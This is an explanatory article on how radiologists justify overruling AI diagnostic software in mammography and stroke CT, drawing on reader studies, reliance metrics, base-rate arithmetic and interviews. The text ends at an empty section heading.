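# How radiologists explain away algorithmic errors

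## What happens when a radiologist and an algorithm disagree?

Many radiologists now read medical images with software that analyses the same image, and the two readings sometimes conflict. For example, the software might mark a bright spot as suspicious on a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms. The radiologist sees a coarse calcium deposit, which is common and almost always harmless, and passes the mammogram as normal. Asked why she overruled the software, she might say that it flags calcium all the time, but she still leaves it on for the next patient.

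Her complaint has some basis. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), two expert radiologists reviewed every lesion that a mammography program had marked. Of the 304 false marks, 105 were on fine calcifications and 33 on coarse ones.

The radiologist in the example explained away the output when she gave a reason to set aside a result that conflicted with her own reading but kept using the tool. Her reason may be a good one, but it may also be wrong about this particular spot, and she cannot tell at the time.

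By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,600 AI-based medical devices, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, according to *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (GigHz, 2026), a company press release about its founder's study. An authorisation does not mean that hospitals use the device.

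### What the tools show, and when

The oldest kind of output is the prompt, a mark on the image at a place the reader should check. The mammography software of the 1990s and 2000s, which radiologists call computer-aided detection (CAD), mostly produced prompts. Newer tools often add a score. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a program called FxMammo, which gives each view of each breast a risk score from 0% to 100% and highlights suspicious regions in a heat map. The highest score is the patient's score. A triage tool instead reorders the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a reader, by moving scans with a suspected brain haemorrhage or lung clot to the top.

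The form of the output affects what counts as a disagreement. A score conflicts with a radiologist's reading of "normal" only above some cutoff, and Goh and colleagues gave their readers several cutoffs to choose from. Software can also score a breast correctly but mark the wrong place. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) describes five breasts with eight malignant lesions. The software's breast-level scores were high enough to recall all five women for further tests, but it failed to locate four of the lesions. A radiologist who checked only the marked areas could correctly find nothing there and dismiss the high score, even though the breast contained cancer.

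Radiologists also see the software's output at different times. A worklist flag arrives before the radiologist has opened the scan. Marks and scores may be on the screen while she reads, or appear only after she has recorded her own opinion. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, describes breast screening sites that withheld the software's results until two radiologists had finished reading. If both readers cleared a woman and the software flagged her, the case went to an arbitrator. The sites found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women this way.

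In all these arrangements, a physician makes the final decision. According to the review, no legal liability passes to the software as long as a radiologist or another clinician has that role. The radiologist is therefore responsible for a cancer missed after overruling a correct flag, and for needless tests done after following a false one.

### What counts as explaining away

A radiologist can ignore a tool's output without explaining it away. If she closes the tool's marks without reading them because her queue is long, her reason has nothing to do with what the tool marked, so nothing it marked could change her mind.

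A radiologist who has a reason for overriding the software can also end up distrusting the whole tool. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine in 2026 how a radiologist sees the software make a silly mistake, concludes that it is not smart, and dismisses it. Radiologists who explain an error away limit their distrust to the kind of finding the software got wrong. If they decide that it is poor at calcium, for example, they give little weight to a box around calcium but trust a box around a mass as much as before.

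Explaining away also differs from the explanations that software generates about itself. Some tools produce a saliency map, a heat map meant to show which parts of the image most influenced the model's result. A radiologist may use such a map in her own explanation, but it can be a poor guide. The review cites a test on chest X-rays in which some mapping methods scored only 0.024 to 0.16 on a localisation measure with a maximum of 1.

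The radiologist's remark about calcium appeals to an error pattern, a kind of case that a model repeatedly gets wrong. Such patterns exist. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026), a tool for finding neck fractures on CT raised 14 false alarms. Six came from degenerative changes in the spine, three from old fractures and three from image artefacts.

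Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate systematic errors of this sort, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of a model's errors were random, they argue, the user would do best to follow the model every time if it is better than she is on average, and never if it is worse. An appeal to past errors can only be sound where the errors are systematic and the reader has the pattern right. (A radiologist may also have grounds that owe nothing to the model's record, such as an earlier biopsy of the same spot that the software never received.)

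### Four combinations and two rates

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a woman for further tests, the radiologist's first reading and the model's output may each be right or wrong.

| Radiologist's first reading | Model's output | Conflict? | What can go wrong next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Little, unless she changes her mind for some other reason |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | She keeps her reading, and her error stands (under-reliance) |
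| Right | Wrong | Yes | She gives way and adopts the model's error (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | Nothing alerts her to the shared error |

When a radiologist and an algorithm disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Explaining away a correct output looks the same to the radiologist as explaining away a false one, because in both cases the software contradicts her opinion and she can think of a reason why.

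Radiologists and algorithms often disagree. In the experiment by Goh and colleagues, they disagreed on 16% to 19% of the mammograms, depending on the radiologists' seniority. Disagreements can also arise when the algorithm flags nothing. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) covers X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. In 86 instances, most of the radiologists disagreed with the tool, and in 52 of these they correctly saw a fracture that it had missed.

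Schemmer and colleagues derive two rates from the cases of conflict. Relative AI reliance is how often a reader who was wrong accepts correct advice:

*relative AI reliance = cases where the reader was wrong, the model was right and the reader switched ÷ all cases where the reader was wrong and the model was right*

Relative self-reliance is how often a reader who was right resists wrong advice:

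*relative self-reliance = cases where the reader was right, the model was wrong and the reader held firm ÷ all cases where the reader was right and the model was wrong*

The rates of self-reliance and AI reliance both run from 0 to 1. A radiologist who overrules every conflicting output scores 1 on self-reliance and 0 on AI reliance, and one who always defers to the algorithm scores the reverse, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

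In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first unaided and then with a model's advice. The researchers picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice kept a correct answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But when their own answer was wrong, the same participants accepted correct advice only 30% of the time and kept their answer the other 70%. They kept their answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, which suggests they were being stubborn rather than spotting bad advice. A second group, which also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the model, accepted correct advice 39% of the time and resisted wrong advice 69% of the time, so they were slightly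 better at telling good advice from bad.

Whether radiologists behave like this is a separate question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which tested novices. Only about half of the experiments used these two rates. An older method counts every wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the reader had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Researchers can separate these cases only if they record the reader's first opinion. When the software's marks are on the screen from the start, there is no such record, so no one can tell from a correct report whether the radiologist saw the tumour herself or the software corrected her.

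### Trust and automation bias

Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the model's output determines the radiologist's decision, whereas trust is an attitude. A radiologist may trust a tool in general and still reject a particular flag.

Calibrated trust matches how often the tool is right in the kind of case at hand. Kottler gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. If the same tool were right 95% of the time overall, a radiologist who trusted it that much on every scan would trust it far too much when the patient had moved and slightly too little otherwise. Kottler suggests comparing each radiologist's rate of acceptance with the tool's accuracy, and talking to anyone who accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is right 95% of the time. This would catch gross over-reliance, but it would miss a radiologist who rejects five results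 in 100 that are not the five the tool got wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the absence of one, against other available evidence. Knowable Magazine uses a separate term, automation complacency, for trusting the absence of an alert. Automation bias is the opposite of explaining away, in which the reader defends her own judgement too easily. The same radiologist can do both in one morning. For example, she might dismiss the boxes the software draws round calcium, then pass over a faint mass because the software left it unmarked.

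### Why most screening flags are false

Even a good tool produces mostly false flags when the disease is rare. Suppose 10,000 women are screened and 60 have cancer. A tool with a sensitivity of 90% flags 90% of the women with cancer, which is 54. If its specificity is 95%, it leaves 95% of the 9,940 healthy women unflagged and flags the other 497. Of the 551 flags, 54 are correct, or about one in ten.

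Better sensitivity would hardly change this. If the tool caught all 60 cancers, still only 11% of its flags would be correct. Halving the false flags would help more, but fewer than one flag in five would still be correct.

So a radiologist who dismissed flags by tossing a coin, or for a worthless reason, would be right about nine times in ten when she dismissed one. Being right most of the time is therefore very little evidence that her reason is good. To show that it is, the cancer rate among the flags she dismisses must be clearly lower than the rate among all the flags she disputes. That overall rate will itself be below one in ten, because she will have seen many of the 54 cancers unaided and does not dispute those flags.

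Experiments can hide the problem. Goh and colleagues, following a common practice in reader studies, built a set of 500 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. On that set, the hypothetical tool would flag 225 cancers and 12 or 13 healthy women, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. The harm from habitually dismissing flags would be obvious in such an experiment, but in a screening clinic the same habit could be mistaken for good judgement.

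Real tools can flag far more cases than the tool in the example. In *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution* (2026), a program rated 840 of 2,390 Mexican women as medium or high risk, while radiologists judged 257 cases suspicious. The program and the radiologists must have disagreed on at least 583 women, about a quarter of the total.

It often takes a long time to learn whether the radiologist or the algorithm was right. If the radiologist recalls the woman, a biopsy may settle the matter fairly soon, but if the radiologist dismisses the flag, there is usually no biopsy, and the error shows up only if cancer is diagnosed later. Goh and colleagues counted a mammogram without a biopsy as cancer-free only if the woman had gone 24 months without a breast cancer diagnosis. Many dismissed flags are never resolved, which also biases the records that researchers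 later study.

A second radiologist can review a disagreement quickly, but that opinion is weaker evidence of who was right. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared software output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found differences in the presence, number, size or location of nodules in 546. A thoracic radiologist who reviewed the conflicts sided with the original report in all but two. The software may have been wrong nearly every time, or radiologists may tend to agree with one another, and this kind of comparison cannot show which. The radiologist at the workstation has less information than the reviewer did, and must decide from the image, what she knows of the patient, and what she remembers of the program's earlier mistakes.

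## How did mammogram readers account for prompts they thought wrong?

The closest descriptions of radiologists explaining away a tool's output come from British breast screening around 2000. Researchers in computing and sociology sat with people reading mammograms with CAD, watched what they did when the software marked a spot, and asked them to say what they were thinking.

Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003), in *‘Repairing’ the Machine*, reported an ethnographic study in which they observed mammogram readers at work during a clinical trial of a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool. They argued that clinical trials overlook the social and collaborative side of medical work. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, combined observations from the trial with others from everyday screening. The tool was the R2 ImageChecker,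 which in one study placed about two prompts on the average case. In the trial, 50 experienced readers judged 180 cases, a third of them cancers, both with and without prompts. The films hung on a standard viewer, and the prompts appeared on a paper printout of the same films.

The observations took about a month. Readers thought aloud as they worked through the cases. The researchers filmed the sessions, reviewed the recordings in detail, and later asked readers about the cases they had found difficult, especially those that had taken a long time.

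An earlier study by two of the same researchers quotes its readers much more. In *Computer-Aided Mammography*, Hartswood and Procter (1999) studied a different tool, PROMAM, which was still in development. PROMAM printed an irregular outline round a suspected cluster of calcium specks and an ellipse round an ill-defined lesion, a dense patch with no clear edge, which might be a tumour. Three radiologists from a Scottish screening centre went through 144 cases with 343 prompts, classifying every prompted feature and commenting as they went. In a later trial, five radiologists used PROMAM on sets of about 100 archived cases, in conditions closer to a clinic's, and gave interviews after each session.

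### From the prompt to a reason

When readers saw a prompt, they looked at the marked place on the film and tried to work out what the prompt "meant". Alberdi and colleagues found that readers thought it very important to find something in that particular mammogram that could have triggered the mark.

Readers often attributed these prompts to a composite shadow, an apparent lump created where layers of normal tissue overlap in the X-ray. They could "pick apart" such a shadow, for example by comparing the two views of the breast. If the lump appeared in only one view, it was probably overlapping tissue. The reader had then judged what the spot was and could explain why the software had marked it, so she could set the prompt aside.

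Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, reproduce two more dismissals. One reader, faced with a whole row of marks, said they were "all on innocent things". Another thought a mark was on an artefact, a flaw in the image, and had seen the same thing before: "it's often along the edge of the film". The remark about innocent things is a judgement about the tissue on that film. The remark about the film's edge appeals to an error pattern, and so depends on what the reader remembers of other films. (Procter and colleagues call the tool a prototype, although Alberdi and colleagues identify it as the ImageChecker, a commercial product.)

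One radiologist using PROMAM gave both kinds of reason when the software marked a streak of slightly denser tissue as a possible mass. She said that it seemed to pick up streaks like this, and that the streak was fibrous strands left behind as the breast tissue shrank with age.

Readers sometimes found a prompt useful even when they attributed it to something harmless. The same radiologist looked at a case with three prompts for calcium. Two marked clusters that worried her enough to recall the woman, and the third probably marked a harmless calcified blood vessel. She would not have recalled anyone for the vessel alone, but she called the prompt helpful because any further calcium was worth checking in a woman with two suspicious clusters.

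Readers already gave each other reasons of this kind. In many British clinics two readers examined each mammogram, and Hartswood and Procter saw first readers leave notes for the second about features they had decided were harmless. "BT" stood for breast tissue, "NRC" for no real change since the last films, and "Comp CC OK" for a shadow that was missing from the other view. One reader said the notes let the second reader know that someone had seen the feature and what they thought of it. A reader who dismissed a prompt was therefore treating it as she would any odd-looking feature that a colleague might ask about.

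Sometimes readers could not explain a prompt. Alberdi and colleagues heard remarks like "I don't know why it's prompted that". One PROMAM prompt indicated calcium where a radiologist could see none. She wondered aloud whether she should recall the woman anyway, then overrode the prompt, reasoning that something she could not see "can't be that worrying". Hartswood and Procter point out that this is uncomfortable for readers, who know that early cancers may leave only very faint signs.

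PROMAM sometimes marked one stretch of a calcified vessel but not the next, which could also puzzle radiologists, because to them both stretches were the same harmless thing. The software applied a simple rule for clusters, and calcium in a vessel satisfies that rule while it is still broken into fragments. One radiologist, who did not know the rule, guessed that the marked stretch stood out better because it lay against dark fat.

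### The tool's biography

As they collected explanations, readers built up what Alberdi and colleagues call a "biography" of the tool, a set of beliefs about what it would and would not mark. The researchers report that readers often said they had expected a particular prompt. Readers sometimes dismissed the prompt immediately if they had already judged the feature benign. But according to the researchers, they did not simply ignore expected prompts or stop taking them seriously.

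The interviews about PROMAM suggest that some radiologists gave expected prompts less attention. One said she could predict about half of the prompts and could forget about a predicted one as soon as it appeared. Another said she very quickly dismissed the prompts she expected, "without looking again".

Predicting prompts was less careless than it sounds, because the radiologists had instructions to examine the films before the prompt sheet. A radiologist who predicted a prompt had therefore already looked at the feature and formed an opinion of it. Hartswood and Procter defend prediction for this reason, but their defence does not cover another habit from the interviews, judging prompts from the printed sheet. An outline shaped like a vessel suggested vascular calcium, and an ellipse along the edge of the chest muscle suggested a false mark. Two of the five radiologists said that, depending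 on their first impression of the sheet, they might look back at the film less carefully or not at all. If such a prompt marked something they had missed on their first look, they could miss it again.

If a reader expects the software to mark a calcified vessel and it does, her correct prediction shows that she understands the software, but not that the calcium is in a vessel. She concluded that from her own reading of the film, and the prompt would have appeared in the same place if she had mistaken a malignant cluster for a vessel.

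Several radiologists came to think that PROMAM marked asymmetries, places where one breast looks denser than the other, which can be a sign of cancer, but it had no such function. Its detector for ill-defined lesions tended to raise false alarms on dense patches, and some of those patches had no counterpart in the other breast because breasts are naturally asymmetric. The readers had assumed that each prompt had a sensible diagnostic purpose, and they came up with one that fit.

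The same assumption led them to judge the tool generously. One radiologist saw a prompt for calcium where there was plainly none, but called it perfectly reasonable because it was in the fold under the breast, where he had known colleagues to miss small cancers. In another case, PROMAM had drawn a small ellipse inside a large one, and a radiologist wondered whether it had found a second mass within the first. The two ellipses were unrelated, because the software searched for lesions at four different sizes independently.

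Procter and colleagues conclude that a biography of this sort was likely to be "partial and inaccurate". Radiologists interpret mammograms using what they know of breast anatomy and the physics of X-rays, but they had no comparable knowledge of how the software worked, only a memory of what it had marked. In *Suspicious Minds*, Slack, Procter and colleagues describe reading mammograms as itself partly a matter of "recipe knowledge", a sociologist's term for practical rules that people follow without needing to know why they work. They also argue that users' trust in a tool depends partly on how well they can make sense of its behaviour. If so, readers could have come to trust PROMAM partly because of a wrong theory about asymmetry.

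### Repairing the machine

Hartswood and colleagues call the work of making sense of prompts "repair". The term comes from the study of conversation, where a speaker repairs a misunderstanding by rephrasing when a listener looks puzzled. CAD software could not rephrase a prompt, so the reader had to do all the repair.

A prompt marks an area where something met the software's criteria. A reader still has to establish what it is, whether it matters, and how to justify the answer to other readers. Hartswood and colleagues describe this as the work of "professional vision", the trained ways of seeing that members of an occupation share and can defend to one another. On this account, the usable output of CAD is the prompt plus the reader's interpretation of it.

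A human first reader who notes a composite shadow picks out a feature that both readers consider worth a comment and gives a reason for passing it. According to Procter and colleagues, a prompt marks an area as suspicious without giving a reason. The reader has to supply the reasoning herself before she can disagree with the prompt. They argue that CAD of this kind created extra work and could not have replaced the first reader.

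"Repair" is a slightly misleading word here, because the tool did not change. A reader who decided that ImageChecker had marked an artefact changed only her own understanding of the software, which would mark the next such artefact in the same way. A mechanic can test a repair by running the machine, but ImageChecker would run the same way even if the reader had misunderstood it, so she could not test her explanation like that.

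### From a cue to a piece of evidence

The designers of both tools intended prompts only to draw the reader's attention to spots she might have overlooked. She was then supposed to decide on her own whether to recall the woman, without treating a prompted feature as more suspicious or reading anything into the absence of a prompt.

Some readers let the presence or absence of a prompt influence whether they recalled a patient. One ImageChecker user, looking at the mammogram of a woman with dense breasts, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that with it she would probably recall, even though the spot did not look like a mass. The reader had seen the spot and was undecided, and the prompt moved her towards recall. Alberdi and colleagues also saw readers treat the lack of a prompt as a reason not to recall.

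With PROMAM this happened even though the radiologists had learned in training that prompts had no diagnostic significance. In 11 of 16 interviews they said that prompts had affected at least one recall decision in the session. In some cases the prompt drew attention to something the radiologist had overlooked, as the designers intended. In others the radiologist had been undecided and the prompt settled the decision. One radiologist compared a prompt to another reader's opinion, saying he might let a feature go if he alone had noticed it, but not once somebody else had. Several described the absence of a prompt as reassuring, and one added that it might be "falsely reassuring sometimes".

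In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, the report of the ImageChecker trial, Taylor, Champness and colleagues suggest that the tool may have failed to help partly because its prompts could not serve as decision aids. The observers nevertheless saw readers using them that way.

Readers dismissed many prompts but were reassured when there were none, and these attitudes are consistent if a tool marks nearly everything. Suppose it marks 90% of the mammograms that show cancer and 70% of those that do not. A mark then raises the odds of cancer by less than a third (0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.3), whereas the absence of marks cuts them to a third of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.33). Alberdi and colleagues make a similar argument without the numbers, and say that one could call the readers' approach rational. Its weakness is that readers relied on the tool mostly when the film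 was ambiguous, and in the trial data the tool was more likely to be wrong on the cases that readers also found hard.

The drift also makes mistakes in the biography more serious. One PROMAM user noticed asymmetries that the software had not marked. They did not worry her, and she spoke of a "comfort factor", as though the software had checked them and ruled them out. But PROMAM never compared one breast with the other. The lack of a prompt meant only that it had found no calcium cluster or ill-defined lesion there.

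### Skill, or a story nobody checks?

These readers were arguably turning a crude tool into a useful one. They usually went back to the film to find out what had triggered a prompt, and some of their theories about the software were sound, such as the one about streaks of dense tissue. Users of ImageChecker reported recalling women they would not have recalled without a prompt, so they cannot have explained every prompt away. In an earlier experiment with PROMAM, radiologists tolerated far more false prompts than laboratory work had suggested they would, and said that these prompts helped them understand how the system behaved. Hartswood and Procter therefore thought it was a mistake to expect people to use such a tool well if they had to treat it as a black box.

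Other observations suggest that readers relied on untested explanations of the tool. The belief about asymmetry survived because false prompts repeatedly seemed to confirm it. Some radiologists dismissed prompts based on their outline on a sheet of paper. When Alberdi and colleagues compared the readers' decisions with the truth about the trial cases, they found that some prompts readers had dismissed as false were correct.

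Readers at screening clinics also had little chance to find out whether they had been wrong to dismiss a prompt. At one centre that Hartswood and Procter visited, the radiologist who first read a batch of films usually saw the women recalled from it at the assessment clinic. One radiologist valued this because she could learn what an unusual feature had turned out to be, and she might not see another like it for years. A dismissed prompt led to no such appointment, and the clinic might discover a mistake only when it reviewed cancers found between screenings, which in Britain were three years apart. By then the reader could have dismissed many other prompts for the same reason.

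I find it hard to see how observation could decide between these accounts. Thinking aloud records the reasons people give, and a reader who says that the software always marks the edge of the film will say so whether the mark is on an artefact or a tumour. She may also misunderstand the software but still judge the patient correctly. The radiologist who thought PROMAM had marked an asymmetry judged the area to be normal breast tissue, and that judgement did not depend on her theory about why the software had marked it.

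The research method may even have produced some of the explanations. The three radiologists who read the 144 PROMAM cases had to classify every prompt on a form while a researcher encouraged them to talk, and Hartswood and Procter concede that the radiologists' detailed understanding of the prompts might be purely an effect of the study. The later trial is partial evidence against this, since radiologists there said they predicted and dismissed prompts even though they didn't have to comment on each one. The ImageChecker trial was artificial in other ways. Readers worked alone, without the earlier mammograms and medical records they would normally consult, on a set of cases with far more cancer than a clinic would see. They also had little time to get to know the tool. Taylor and colleagues thought that readers might make better use of prompts with more practice, though more practice would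 also have given a mistaken biography of the tool more time to become fixed in readers' minds.

To tell skill from storytelling, researchers would need to record the reason for each dismissal and then find out whether the woman had cancer.

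## How do radiologists use a model's known errors to judge its next output?

Radiologists who have used a program for a year or two often know some of the mistakes it tends to make. In *Radiologists' Usage of Diagnostic AI Systems*, Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl (2022) studied such a group at a German university hospital, where almost all the radiologists regularly used a program that assessed strokes on CT scans. In autumn 2017, nearly two years after the hospital introduced the program, one of the researchers and an assistant spent two days in the department. They watched radiologists at work and interviewed 14 of them, from assistant physicians to a chief physician.

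Mammogram readers who worked with early CAD had to piece together a "biography" of the tool from the prompts they happened to see. The German radiologists had more information, because their department had measured the program's accuracy and a small group had taken a training course that covered its possible errors. All 14 used the same program on similar patients, so they probably saw much the same mistakes, but they used that knowledge very differently.

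### The stroke score

In most strokes a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the tissue beyond it starts to die. The dead area is called an infarct. In the first hours the signs on CT are often faint, and doctors grade them with the Alberta Stroke Program Early CT Score (ASPECTS). According to *Baseline ASPECTS predicts early neurological deterioration and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*, the score divides the territory of the middle cerebral artery, one of the brain's main arteries, into ten regions. Each region that looks unaffected earns one point, and a region that looks abnormally dark or swollen earns none:

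*ASPECTS = 10 − number of regions with visible damage*

Ten therefore means no visible early damage, and zero means damage in every region. (Jussupow and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, but a radiologist they quote took 10 out of 10 as reassuring, which is the correct reading.)

The program calculated this score and coloured the regions it classified as damaged. Most radiologists decided whether the patient was having a stroke before they looked at its output, because even a fast result came too late. They consulted it mainly afterwards, when they wrote a detailed report on which parts of the brain were damaged. By then they usually had their own or a colleague's reading to compare with the program's.

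### Two errors that the staff knew about

The radiologists knew that the program sometimes mistook an old infarct for an acute one. An old infarct is the scar of an earlier stroke and needs no emergency treatment. They could often rule out a fresh stroke using the clinical information the hospital collected from every suspected stroke patient. For example, if the program marked an area as acute, but the patient's records showed a stroke there three years earlier and the new symptoms pointed to another part of the brain, the mark was probably wrong.

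They had also linked some of the program's errors to certain ranges of grey values in the image. Radiologists who knew this double-checked any result from an area with those values.

In both situations, the radiologist can soundly set the output aside only if she knows that the program tends to get this kind of case wrong and that her patient is such a case. Only the second point requires a check. Checking the patient's history is stronger than looking again at a grey area, because the history adds evidence that neither the program nor her first look at the scan supplied. In a second look, the same person reads the same image, so she may repeat her own mistake.

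Even the history has limits, since a patient with an old infarct can have a new stroke right beside it. *External Validation of e‐ASPECTS Software for Interpreting Brain CT in Stroke* (Mair, White and colleagues, 2022) tested a program of the same kind on scans from 4,100 patients with suspected stroke. Experts checked 3,912 of the scans for earlier damage and found old stroke lesions on 49%. A radiologist who dismissed the program's marks because "it confuses old infarcts with new ones" could give that reason for about half of such patients.

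One assistant physician in the German study described the reverse error, in which the program mistook a fresh infarct for an old one or failed to recognise it as acute. If the program errs in both directions, a radiologist who believes only that it misjudges the age of infarcts can use that belief to dismiss either a mark or the absence of one. The belief is only useful if the radiologist also knows which kinds of infarct lead to which error.

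### Three responses to disagreement

Jussupow and colleagues found that each radiologist dealt with disagreement in one of three ways.

Some radiologists compensated for the program's mistakes or their own. When the program contradicted them, they reconsidered their first impression, asked what kinds of error the program typically made, and looked for more information. An assistant physician said of the score, "I will not just write down the number if I do not understand why." The hospital's protocol helped because it already included scans of blood flow and blood vessels, depending on the clinical situation, and further steps if the radiologist was still uncertain.

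Other radiologists also knew in detail when the program typically went wrong, but they used this knowledge to reject its output without going back to the particulars of the case. In the relatively few cases where its output contradicted their own judgment, they assumed the program was wrong. They did this during the urgent first decision, when a delay could harm the patient.

The remaining radiologists focused on errors. They rejected contradictory outputs both during the urgent decision and later, when they had time to look. They justified this by citing errors they had seen, or thought they had seen, without trying to find out what caused them. They did not change their minds even when confronted with their own department's measurements, which put the program's accuracy at about 90%. One assistant physician with seven years in radiology thought the software was "rarely right".

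These responses varied with radiologists' attitudes to the program's agreement, their habits of use, and their diagnostic self-efficacy (a physician's belief in their own ability to make correct diagnoses).

| Response to disagreement | What known errors led to | When the program agreed | Use of the program | Diagnostic self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating for mistakes | A check of this case | More confidence in the diagnosis | Intensified | Low to medium |
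| Rejecting without detailed consideration | Dismissal without a check | A sign that the program was accurate | Deflected to juniors | Medium to high |
| Focusing on errors | Distrust of the whole program | Little or no interest | Abandoned, or close to it | Mostly high |

Radiologists who intensified their use consulted the program for every stroke and valued it as a backup when they were tired. Those who deflected it recommended it to less experienced colleagues but gave it almost no influence on their own diagnoses. The chief physician said that he had seen many strokes and did not rely on the program, but that it could nudge a beginner in the right direction. Those who had abandoned the program left its results out of their reports and suggested that the hospital remove it. They no longer explained away individual outputs because they had rejected the program as a whole.

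The same knowledge of the program's typical mistakes thus led some radiologists to check and gave others a reason not to. The contrast is clearest among the deflecting radiologists, who taught juniors about these mistakes so that the juniors would take them into account. One senior physician began his interview by listing the mistakes and explaining that radiologists had to evaluate the program actively. He later said that he liked to test its accuracy, but that its disagreement did not affect his judgement.

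### Is a quick rejection reasonable?

A radiologist who is more accurate than the program will usually be right when they disagree, but perhaps less often than she expects. Suppose she judges 95% of patients correctly and the program 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. She is right and the program wrong for 9.5% of patients (0.95 × 0.10), while the program is right and she is wrong for 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). They disagree about 14% of patients, and the program is right about nearly a third of those. If she rejected every output that contradicted her judgment, she would make half as many mistakes as the program, but she would also reject every output that could have corrected her.

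Knowing the program's error pattern can improve these odds, but only if the radiologist finds out which of her disagreements with the program fit that pattern. Time pressure is a reasonable excuse for skipping this check in the first minutes, but not for leaving it undone when she writes the report. Several deflecting radiologists said that the program did not influence their decisions at all.

The radiologists who compensated for the program's mistakes were less careful when it agreed with them. One assistant physician said a quick pass over the images was enough if nothing looked critical and the score was 10 out of 10. Clinical studies had found that the program's specificity was 90% to 95% but its sensitivity was about 50%. At those rates, a normal result cuts the odds of damage roughly in half (0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56), which modestly supports reading the scan faster. When the radiologist and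 the program are both wrong, there is no disagreement to remind her of the program's weaknesses, even if she knows them.

### How much can 14 interviews show?

The study is good evidence that a program's errors do not by themselves determine how radiologists respond, because colleagues who used the same program in the same department reacted differently. The study cannot show how common each response is elsewhere, because it covered one site and 14 interviewees, each of whom referred the researchers to the next.

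The link with self-efficacy is more doubtful. The researchers classified each radiologist's self-efficacy from three survey questions and the interview. They rated one assistant physician's self-efficacy as low, despite a self-reported 7 out of 10 on the survey, because of remarks about being young and pessimistic about diagnoses in general. That may well have been the better judgement, but the researchers also used the interviews to determine how each radiologist used the program. If a radiologist says that she can make a proper diagnosis and therefore needs no feedback from software, her statement is evidence of both high self-efficacy and abandonment, so some of the association may come from the method.

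A radiologist's position could also explain some of it. Scarbrough (2024), in *The AI of the Beholder*, found that radiology professionals in England's National Health Service made sense of AI differently depending on their role. A chief physician is responsible for how juniors use a program and might recommend it to them for that reason, however confident he is. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), a survey of radiologists who used a tool for detecting brain haemorrhage, offers a weak parallel to the German finding. Specialists in brain imaging more often said that the time spent reviewing false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, but the difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

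Jussupow and colleagues also did not know whether the radiologists or the program had been right. The interviews produced eight examples about specific patients, and most were about mistakes the program had made. As the researchers suspected, people remember and retell the conflicts they won. The study therefore cannot show that compensating led to better diagnoses than quick rejection, though it gives good reasons to expect that it did.

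### Were the error patterns real?

Mair and colleagues provide some evidence on whether radiologists could be right about old infarcts. The program, e-ASPECTS, wrongly reported signs of stroke damage on 12% of the scans, against 2% for the experts. However, its scores differed no more from the experts' on scans with signs of earlier brain damage than on other scans. This surprised the researchers, because a study of 119 patients had found that earlier damage did increase the difference.

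This result does not refute the German radiologists. Mair and colleagues grouped old infarcts with general brain shrinkage and white matter changes, and 87% of the scans had at least one of the three. An effect specific to old infarcts could easily disappear in so broad a category. The two studies may also have tested different software, since Mair and colleagues used later versions of one product and Jussupow and colleagues do not name their program. Larger differences were associated with thicker image slices and more severe strokes, among other things.

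When Mair and colleagues ran 99 scans through e-ASPECTS twice, it returned the same result for each scan both times. Its errors are therefore repeatable on the same scan, but a radiologist reading a new patient's scan needs to know whether the program will repeat a mistake it made on a similar one. Rejecting its marks too quickly can also mean missing real damage. e-ASPECTS detected signs of stroke in 68% of the patients who had one, compared with 58% for the experts, so some of the marks that an expert would have called false were probably real.

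Error rates can also differ a great deal between hospitals. *Assessing the eligibility of Brainomix e-ASPECTS for acute stroke imaging* (2025) reports 96.3% accuracy, while an earlier evaluation of the same product in a fairly similar group of patients found 77%. A radiologist who moved from one hospital to the other might be wrong to expect the same errors.

Collecting a program's mistakes and reviewing them together is a more reliable way to establish error patterns. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* (2025), an independent radiologist re-examined a program's errors on chest X-rays. Nipple and shoulder blade shadows, and blood vessels running straight towards the viewer, commonly caused false alarms. Readers may be better at rejecting errors with such recognisable causes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched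 double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 63% of the false flags on harmless coarse calcium but only 21% of those on benign masses. However, coarse calcium is also easier to recognise without knowing anything about the software.

### What the software does not know

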